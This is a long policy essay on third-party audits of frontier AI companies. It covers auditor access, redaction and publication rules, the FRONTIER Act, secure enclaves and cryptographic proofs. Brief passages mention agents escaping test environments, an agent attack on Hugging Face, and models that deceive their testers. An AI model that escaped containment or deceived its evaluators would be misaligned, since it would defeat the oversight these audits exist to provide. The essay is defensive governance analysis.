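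Only an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary could do the continuing assessments. The company's security rules for an IVO would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. It would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, which would make it harder for the company to soften a report before an official sees it. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. For lesser faults, the bill leaves the rules on when a company must carry out the IVO's corrections to later regulations.

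The company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of an assessment within 30 days of receiving it, and say what kind of material it had removed and why. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could then object that the company had removed too much. If an IVO delivered its assessment on 1 March, the company could publish on 31 March, and the Under Secretary would have until 30 April to rule on an objection made on the day of publication. The Under Secretary could read the full assessment before ruling.

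None of the other American laws has a procedure like this for checking redactions. But neither the IVO nor a journalist can ask for a review, and the procedure doesn't cover the yearly audits. The bill also doesn't require anyone to tell readers, as METR does in its redaction statements, whether the conclusions depend on the redacted material.

Some of the most useful documents would stay private. An IVO that learns a company's safeguards are no longer adequate must send the government a supplementary report within seven days, but the duty to publish covers only the regular reports. The company's reply to each assessment, and the IVO's opinion of that reply, also go only to the government. The public would not learn whether the company had fixed a reported fault, at least until the next report. The PCAOB, by contrast, eventually publishes quality-control faults that an accounting firm doesn't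 fix. Under the bill, freedom-of-information requests also wouldn't cover what the government receives.

### Support and criticism

Supporters like that the bill leaves technical standards to specialists who can update them. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects IVOs to compete on their reputations and to fear losing their licences. But a company chooses its own IVO, so a reputation for leniency could win business, as it can in accounting. Investors can sue accountants, whereas the bill would protect an IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. That protection might persuade more organisations to become IVOs, but it makes the threat of losing a licence much more important.

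King also points out that the duties apply only to developers that pass both the revenue and the spending threshold. A company that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would therefore face no outside check. He would let either threshold trigger the duties.

OpenAI backs the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Lehane explains that OpenAI prefers federal assessments because the government could set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. In *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also saw flaws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics attacked the "aggressive auditing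 regime" in an earlier draft.

The main dispute is over state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a ban on new state obligations covering transparency, auditing and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that the ban would take effect immediately, while the market for federal assessments would take years to develop.

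The length of the gap depends on the duty. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027. Large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to hire a compliance auditor, only two months after the Illinois audits would have begun. They would also have until then to publish a safety framework under the bill, though California already requires one. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and then licensed an IVO immediately, the largest developers wouldn't have to hire one until late August 2028. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. This would close the gap with little effect on the bill's other aims.

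Critics also worry about what happens after an incident. The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does, counting loss of control of a model even if nobody gets hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute for AI Policy, interprets loss of control as covering any model that escapes its testing environment, and asks Congress to define the term so that companies can't argue otherwise. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, but the post objects that the Under Secretary would have no power to investigate. That objection is fair for most developers, but for the very large ones, the Under Secretary could order a special assessment after an incident and read the IVO's evidence. An investigation like the one at OpenAI would therefore not require the company's invitation.

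The bill was still with two House committees on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had hoped for a committee vote that month and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three senators were negotiating a separate safety bill, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals on 25 November. Any bill the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

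### Whether government evaluators are independent

A government evaluator may need to please politicians, even though it doesn't need an AI company's money or goodwill. The US government's centre for testing AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News carried the story (*AP sources*, 2026) under a headline about concerns for the centre's independence.

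This arrangement could let the White House press for a lenient verdict on a company it favours or a harsh one on a critic. It is not evidence that anyone has changed a test result. The Commerce Department already answers to the president, and the White House has good reason to want results quickly when it has to respond to a dangerous model. But a company that receives a bad result can now more easily claim that politics influenced the verdict.

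King's approach would limit the damage, because the centre would develop measurement methods while private IVOs judged the companies. Political pressure could still reach the IVOs through their licences. The Canary Institute's post points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote or a fixed term, and that the bill provides no money for the job. The Under Secretary would also decide every dispute over redactions. State attorneys general could at least object, and some will usually belong to the opposing party.

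An agency is harder to abolish if it is written into law. The Canary Institute's post cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up by executive order in 2022 to investigate major computer break-ins. The administration dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the AI testing centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law wouldn't by itself stop officials from pressuring the centre's staff.

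The EU has a similar problem because its AI Office is part of the Commission, which also wants to help European AI companies grow. The Commission chooses any outside experts it uses for an evaluation, and it isn't obliged to publish what they find.

### What contracts still decide

Even under the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, METR's access to Anthropic would depend on a contract. Anthropic could satisfy the law by hiring a different auditor, and could then give METR less access or none.

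The American laws also make the company publish the auditor's report and give the auditor no separate right to publish. An auditor who thinks the company has removed too much can't say so publicly if the confidentiality agreement forbids it. Under the bill, an IVO could refer a suspected violation to the attorney general, but an ordinary compliance auditor couldn't. METR's contract with Anthropic is better for readers in this respect because it allows redaction statements.

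The auditor and the company also have to settle by contract what access is "reasonably necessary", the test in both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act. An auditor testing whether a model lies might ask for its activations, while the company offers 3,000 transcripts and argues that they are enough. Neither text mentions activations, retraining, computing power or a minimum number of days for the work. The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for IVO assessments by regulation. Until then, the auditor can accept the company's offer, record the limit in the report, or refuse the job, which a less demanding competitor could then take.

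## Rules for access and publication in AI audits

Rules for auditing private models and accounts differ in what the auditor may see, what the public may read, who pays for the audit, and what happens to a firm that withholds evidence or ignores the findings.

| Regime | Auditor's access | What the public gets | Who pays | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own model validation | Code, data, documents, staff | Nothing | The bank | Managers can restrict or reject the model |
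| US bank examination | All the bank's affairs, by law | Final enforcement orders, totals | The agency, partly from fees on banks | Compulsory repairs, worse ratings, fines |
| Federal Reserve stress test | Detailed loan data from each bank | Models, scenarios, results | The Federal Reserve | Higher capital requirement |
| State review of insurance prices | Model, data and reasons, on request | Filings, often without trade secrets | The state | Rejection of the prices |
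| Audit of company accounts | All financial records | Opinion, critical audit matters | The company | No clean opinion; the SEC may reject the accounts |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, by contract | Conclusions, redacted evidence, redaction statement | Donors, plus free use of models | Publicity |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreed models, records and staff | Reports after redaction | Varies; METR and Transluce take no fee | Publicity |
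| EU AI Act | Documents and model, on the Commission's demand | Summary of training data | The Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| EU Digital Services Act | All relevant data, premises | Redacted audit report | The platform | Fines |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Everything reasonably necessary | Summary, redacted report | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
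| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Records, systems, staff | Summary, redacted report | The developer | Government can suspend a model in an emergency |

Evaluators inside AI companies have fairly good access but almost no power to impose sanctions. Dario Amodei defended embedded evaluators by comparing them to bank supervisors, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges is right about the authority but goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check, since Anthropic agreed to revise a public risk report after METR criticised it. Still, a rule that works in finance may work less well at an AI company that can break it without penalty.

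### Four proposals for access

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1, the most rigorous practice at the time, for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. METR's autumn work at Anthropic has some features of level 2, because METR studied data from across the company, but it could not have ruled out deception.

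Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, each combining access to the model with information about it. At the lowest level, the auditor can query the model and learns basic facts, such as which topics the company excluded from its training data. The middle level adds word probabilities, further training on the auditor's own data, and a description of how the company ran its tests. At the highest level, the auditor also gets activations, full internal test reports and direct access to the safety filters. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates, the middle one for significant jumps in ability, and the highest for step changes. They believe the levels match the standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining what that means in practice. But a single level can bundle things that an auditor needs separately. For example, an auditor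 checking whether a company reported its test results honestly needs the full reports but may have no use for activations.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower kind of review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. It sorts the evidence into four categories and rates how confidential each item is.

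| Category | Examples | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: how the company intends to govern itself | Organisation charts, signed statements, board minutes | Public to medium |
| Procedural: how it puts its policies into practice | Process documents, incident reports, approval emails | Low to medium |
| Operational: what staff do from day to day | Interviews, meetings, message threads, walkthroughs | Low to high |
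| Technical: the models and the systems around them | Test results, logs, monitoring tools, weights | High, except for ordinary API access |

Homewood and colleagues rate confidentiality by type of document, but a document's contents can matter more. They rate internal reports, including incident reports, as low in confidentiality, but a report on how an agent escaped its test environment could be among a company's most sensitive papers.

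The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026) proposes giving embedded evaluators the same access as a company's "highly privileged employees", except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Evaluators would have access to the systems, data and rooms that senior staff use for similar risk assessments. They could also talk to staff one to one and contact the board directly. More than 100 people have signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

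The employee standard is the easiest of these to check, because anyone can ask whether the company's own risk team could open a given file. It also spares auditors from having to list every file they might need in advance. However, it lets an AI company withhold evidence from the auditor by withholding it from its own risk team. Bank examiners, the obvious model for the standard, can demand a record that no risk team has ever seen and question whoever wrote it under oath. A better rule would therefore add a minimum list of evidence that the auditor gets even if the company's own assessors don't.

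### The least access that can test a claim

Auditors and companies could draw up such a list by starting with the claims they want to test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the basic point in its title, and the experiments on learned models support it.

| Claim | Least access that can test it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats two groups alike | Thousands of answers | Groups and uses that nobody tested |
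| The model refuses dangerous requests | Answers, including to replies the auditor has begun | Rare prompts |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A version without refusals, raw reasoning, further training | Better ways of drawing the ability out |
| The company returned the model's real answers | A working copy, or proof of which model answered | Whether customers get the same model |
| Agents behave well inside the company | Logs, raw reasoning, records of how training treated that reasoning | Misconduct that left no trace |
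| Safeguards would stop a rogue agent | Permission to attack them | Methods of attack that nobody tried |
| The company follows its safety framework | Documents, interviews, samples of records | Whether the framework is good enough |
| AI is speeding up the company's research | Internal scores, computing and staffing data, interviews | Errors in data that only the company holds |

The entries are starting points, because nobody can know in advance how much access a new model will require. In the lie-detection experiment, thousands of transcripts compensated for missing activations with one language model but not with three others. The auditor therefore needs a right to ask for more access when the results are ambiguous. If the company refuses, the auditor should report the claim as untested and give the refusal as the reason.

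That rule comes from financial auditing, where it works because a company can lose its stock-exchange listing if its auditor issues a disclaimer. An AI company can tolerate being labelled "untested" unless a law, a large customer or an insurer attaches consequences to the result.

Auditors who ask for the least access test only claims that somebody has thought to make. The OCC's examiners missed JPMorgan's losses in 2012 partly for this reason. An agreement could set aside perhaps a fifth of the auditor's time for searching anywhere the company's own risk team can. Open searches are most valuable where a model might be deceiving its testers. Apollo Research (2026) argues that tests for loss of control have to be "rigorous and hard to game", because agents choose their own strategies and their behaviour is hard to predict.

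The auditor also needs enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but point out that a company may change the model substantially in that time. The auditor could then repeat a sample of the tests on the version that customers will get. Findings can also go out of date after release, so Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each one and have it lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A finding that a model can't run a cyberattack might lapse when the company gives the model new tools. Banks monitor their models after launch for the same reason, even though a loan scorecard may stay the same for years. AI products can change more often, sometimes within a day.

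### Secure rooms, company-run queries and proofs

Companies can let auditors examine secret material without handing it over. The simplest method is a secure room on the company's premises, where the auditor reads documents on the company's computers and can't copy them. Gomez and colleagues list such "clean rooms" among their options for internal auditors, along with access that expires or is limited to a certain number of queries.

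If auditors read files in a secure room, there is no second copy to steal, which is why US bank regulators now let examiners read some files at the bank. The room can't stop auditors from remembering what they read. A company that watches the screen can also see which questions the auditor is pursuing, and if it must approve every page of notes that leaves the room, it can delay the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, under a stricter confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team, like the public, then has to trust their judgement.

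Alternatively, the auditor can write a query and the company can run it. An auditor might ask how many of last month's internal conversations included an attempt to get around a restriction. The company searches its logs and returns a total, so nobody outside the company reads the conversations. Totals can still reveal private facts if the auditor asks for too many. If 212 conversations match among 5,000 employees, and 209 match when the auditor leaves one employee out, that employee had three of the matching conversations. The company can prevent this by refusing queries that differ by only a few people or by adding a little random noise to each total.

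A dishonest company that runs the auditor's queries itself could report a smaller number than it found. The auditor can guard against this by planting some conversations and checking that the search finds them, or by comparing the total with a separate record, as METR did with the agents' message board. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Such summaries carry similar risks, as the errors of METR's AI readers at OpenAI showed.

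When the company runs the queries, it also sees the auditor's questions and could train its next model on them. Google has piloted a way to prevent this. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" in the pilot. The researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Both sides can get this kind of protection from a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The company loads its weights, the auditor loads the questions, and the chip signs a record of the software and weights it ran. Both sides have to trust the chip's maker, and the answers can still reveal something about the model, however well the chip hides the weights.

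Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip. Suppose *W* stands for the model's weights and *r* for a secret random number. Before the audit, the company publishes a fingerprint:

*c* = *H*(*W*, *r*)

*H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and nobody can find different weights with the same fingerprint. When the auditor sends a question *x*, the company returns an answer *y* and a proof that it knows some *W* and *r* for which

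*H*(*W*, *r*) = *c* and *M*(*W*, *x*, *s*) = *y*

Here *M* is the calculation the model performs and *s* is a number that determines its random choices of words. The auditor can check the proof without learning anything about *W* beyond what the answer reveals. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.

The auditor must choose *s*, and only after the company has published *c*. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to some question are dangerous. A company that could choose *s* might draw ten answers in private and return a safe one. It would fail only if all ten were dangerous, which has a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The model would look safe to the auditor even though every proof was valid.

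A proof of this kind shows that the company used the same weights throughout the audit. It doesn't show that customers get those weights, unless their answers carry proofs with the same fingerprint. It also doesn't show whether the model recognised the test. Charnock and colleagues add that privacy-preserving tools must handle large calculations more efficiently before companies can use them reliably at scale, and that current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. For now, many audits can get most of the benefit from a working copy that the auditor runs on the company's servers.

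### The auditor's own security

An auditor with access to several AI companies is an attractive target for attackers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, with support from Google, and drew on 39 experts from government, companies and evaluators.

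Several of the risks don't require a sophisticated attacker. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In August 2025 thieves stole access tokens for a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records, and used the tokens to extract large amounts of data. Hurel and colleagues also warn about accounts that stay open after a job ends. None of their examples shows an AI auditor leaking a company's secrets, but METR had two near-misses in 2026.

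Most of the remedies are ordinary. Each member of the audit team should see only what the task requires, through an account that closes automatically on an agreed date. The team should work on separate devices, and the company should log which files the team opens. Hurel and colleagues divide the duties between the company and the auditor, which makes sense because only the company can cancel its accounts and only the auditor can train its staff. Both should have to report a suspected leak quickly, perhaps within 72 hours, the limit US bank regulators have promised banks.

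Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms' ability to handle sensitive information as high and that of AI evaluators such as METR as medium, so a joint team might be safer as well as more broadly skilled. But large organizations can also fail to protect sensitive information, as the long break-in at the OCC showed.

Security measures can weaken an audit. A log of every file an auditor opens helps to trace a leak, but it could show managers which employee's complaint the auditor is following up. Someone outside the company's management could hold the log and open it only after a suspected leak. A company could also set security conditions that no small auditor can afford. Under the FRONTIER Act, security rules for its continuing assessors must be "narrowly tailored". The same term would be useful in private contracts.

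### Payment and future access

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would bar evaluators from accepting payment that depends on their findings and from having other significant business with the company whose models they evaluate. It also calls for funding that continues when the findings are unwelcome. These conditions resemble the limits on accountants' consulting work. But a company can comply with all of them and still decide which evaluators to invite for its next audit.

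According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's detailed standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and it can't deal with the prospect of future access influencing present work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that donors and career moves tie many of the forum's twelve member organisations closely to the AI industry. Those ties don't show that any particular evaluation was biased. The criticism about job offers is easy to act on, and Brundage and colleagues already recommend waiting periods for people moving between auditors and companies in either direction.

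A pooled fund would help make auditors less dependent on money from the company they audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bringing the founders together. The PCAOB's levy on listed companies is similar, but it is compulsory and the companies don't run the PCAOB. The experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat combined central payment with random assignment of auditors, which an industry fund would lack if it let each company pick its own assessor. For access, the closest equivalent is a fixed term. If a company could end an evaluator's two-year contract only for a serious breach, the evaluator would risk much less by writing a critical report in the first year.

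### Evidence or only a verdict

Cotra argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra expects three benefits. AI companies could learn how their competitors handle problems such as monitoring, in enough detail to try the same methods. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain than employees do from moving fast, could join the debate over safety standards. And readers could tell careful evaluators from lenient ones, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

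The companies' main objection is that competitors will learn from what evaluators publish, which is nearly the same as the first benefit. Society gains if a rival copies a better method of monitoring agents, but dangerous abilities may arrive sooner at more companies if the rival copies a method that makes training much cheaper. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for training methods than for safeguards, although some facts concern both.

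A description of a company's safeguards can help a rival build a better filter, but it can also help an attacker get past those safeguards. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's guidance for evaluators, recommends that they document their methods, the system they tested and the uncertainty of the results, but withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test.

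Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible. The team that investigated the attack on Hugging Face published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators can. That is plausible for what the agents did, because the report quotes their reasoning, but it would be much less plausible for METR's heavily redacted November estimate of research speed.

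### Rules for publication

At one extreme, a company can announce that a review took place and keep everything else private. Homewood and colleagues note that nuclear power plants do this after confidential reviews by their industry association. This gives outsiders very little assurance, because a plant that did badly can make the same announcement.

Auditors should be free to publish their conclusions without the company's approval. Accountants write their own opinions, and METR now has this right at Anthropic. Unlike an accountant's opinion, which has standard wording that reveals no secrets, an AI auditor's conclusion might contain one. In that case, the company could ask for different wording, but not for a milder conclusion. It should also be able to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. OpenAI's comments on the August report led METR to change some of its emphasis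 and tone, so auditors would help readers by publishing a short list of the changes they made at a company's request.

A company should be able to redact evidence only on grounds listed in advance. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. The list doesn't include embarrassment, but "intellectual property" could cover almost everything an AI company knows. The European and Californian laws that let companies redact their own documents have the same problem. The company should therefore have to explain, for each redaction, what a rival or attacker could do with the information.

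Any redacted report should carry a redaction statement like METR's, similar to the "except for" wording in an accountant's qualified opinion. Standard wording would make these statements easier to compare. For example, an auditor could classify each conclusion as fully supported by the published evidence, partly supported by it, or dependent on what the company removed. According to Stan, OpenAI told Reuters that reviewers may say when it has made large cuts, but a small cut can also remove a crucial figure. METR also found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information, so even an honest statement may be vague.

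Companies also need a deadline, or they can suppress a finding by delaying its publication indefinitely. The EU's Code limits most delays to 30 business days for some outside evaluators. For a commissioned audit, the company could have ten business days to propose redactions, after which the auditor may publish. A longer delay can make sense while engineers fix a flaw in a filter. But there may be no known way to remove a dangerous tendency from a trained model, so waiting for a fix could prevent publication permanently.

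When an auditor and a company disagree about a redaction, a third party should decide. The FRONTIER Act would give this job to a government official, and under the Digital Services Act a national regulator already rules on platforms' objections to researchers' requests for data. An industry body could also do it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models, according to Rubio-Licht, after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that brokers fund and the SEC oversees. A body that AI companies funded without similar government oversight would be a poor judge of what they may hide. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB to oversee auditors, and its staff would already have the expertise to settle these disputes. Whoever decides should do so within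 days, and the disputed material should stay secret until then, because nobody can undo a publication. Meanwhile, the auditor should be able to tell readers that the redaction is in dispute.

A regulator should also receive the complete report, as the Digital Services Act already requires. Brundage and colleagues would also give it to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A complete copy does little good if no official reads it. Bank examiners read such files because they have large staffs and can order banks to fix problems, while California's law only requires companies to keep the unredacted text. A regulator that doesn't want to store the secrets could read the report at the auditor's office and keep only a fingerprint of it, made with the same kind of function used for weights. If the company later produced an altered version, its fingerprint wouldn't match.

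Finally, redactions should expire well before the 25 years that the OCC proposes for its bank records, because AI training methods probably lose their commercial value much sooner. A company could be required to justify each redaction again after a year, and the auditor could publish any item that competitors had already made public. Some material should stay secret permanently, such as private conversations or instructions for making a pathogen, because publishing it would be as harmful in ten years as it is today.

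### One number that helps readers and rivals

An invented case shows how these rules could work together. An AI company has told the public that stronger safeguards will be ready in 18 months, before its models become dangerous. Its internal tests suggest that a model would reach the dangerous level with 20 times the effective computing power of the present one. Effective computing power is the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently the company uses it. The company has published that its hardware triples every year. The auditor discovers that its efficiency is also growing, by a factor *e* of 4 a year. The number of months until the dangerous level is

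*t* = 12 × ln 20 ÷ ln(3*e*)

With *e* = 4, *t* is about 14.5 months, so the models would become dangerous before the safeguards are ready. If *e* were 2, *t* would be 20 months and the company's statement would be true. The two dates coincide when *e* is about 2.46.

The company objects to publishing the figure because a rival would learn that such growth is possible. The auditor's draft also explains that a factor of 2.5 came from letting models write their own practice tasks. The auditor could publish several versions.

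| What the auditor publishes about *e* | Months until danger | Does it support the finding? | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, with 2.5 from practice tasks | 14.5 | Yes | The gain and how to get it |
| 4 | 14.5 | Yes | The exact gain |
| Between 3 and 5 | 13 to 16 | Yes, across the whole range | The rough gain |
| More than 2.5 | Under 18 | Yes | A minimum |
| Between 2 and 6 | 12 to 20 | No | The rough gain |
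| Nothing | Not given | Readers must trust the auditor | Nothing |

"Between 3 and 5" is probably the best choice. It hides the method and the exact gain, and every value in the range leads to the same conclusion. "More than 2.5" would reveal less to rivals, but readers couldn't tell whether the safeguards would be a few days or several months late. "Between 2 and 6" would be the worst compromise, because it reveals the rough gain without supporting the finding. The company might prefer "less than 5", which is true but gives readers no information about the danger. Anthropic's public claim in August of a speed-up below 2 had a similar fault.

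The auditor has to hide the exact date as well. A reader who knew that the dangerous level was 14.5 months away could put 20, 3 and 14.5 into the formula and recover *e* = 4. The report should therefore say "13 to 16 months". Later reports can also expose the figure. If the next one put the unchanged figure between 4 and 8, readers could combine the two ranges and conclude that it lay between 4 and 5. The auditor can avoid this by using the same ranges every time.

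The redaction statement would say that the company removed an exact measurement and its explanation because they could help competitors, and that the conclusion holds for every value in the published range. The regulator would get the exact figure, the breakdown and the calculation. If the company argued that even the range was too revealing, the referee could ask whether competitors had already published similar gains. Reviewing the redaction after a year would leave only two or three months before the models were due to become dangerous, so in this case the auditor should insist on a review after six months.
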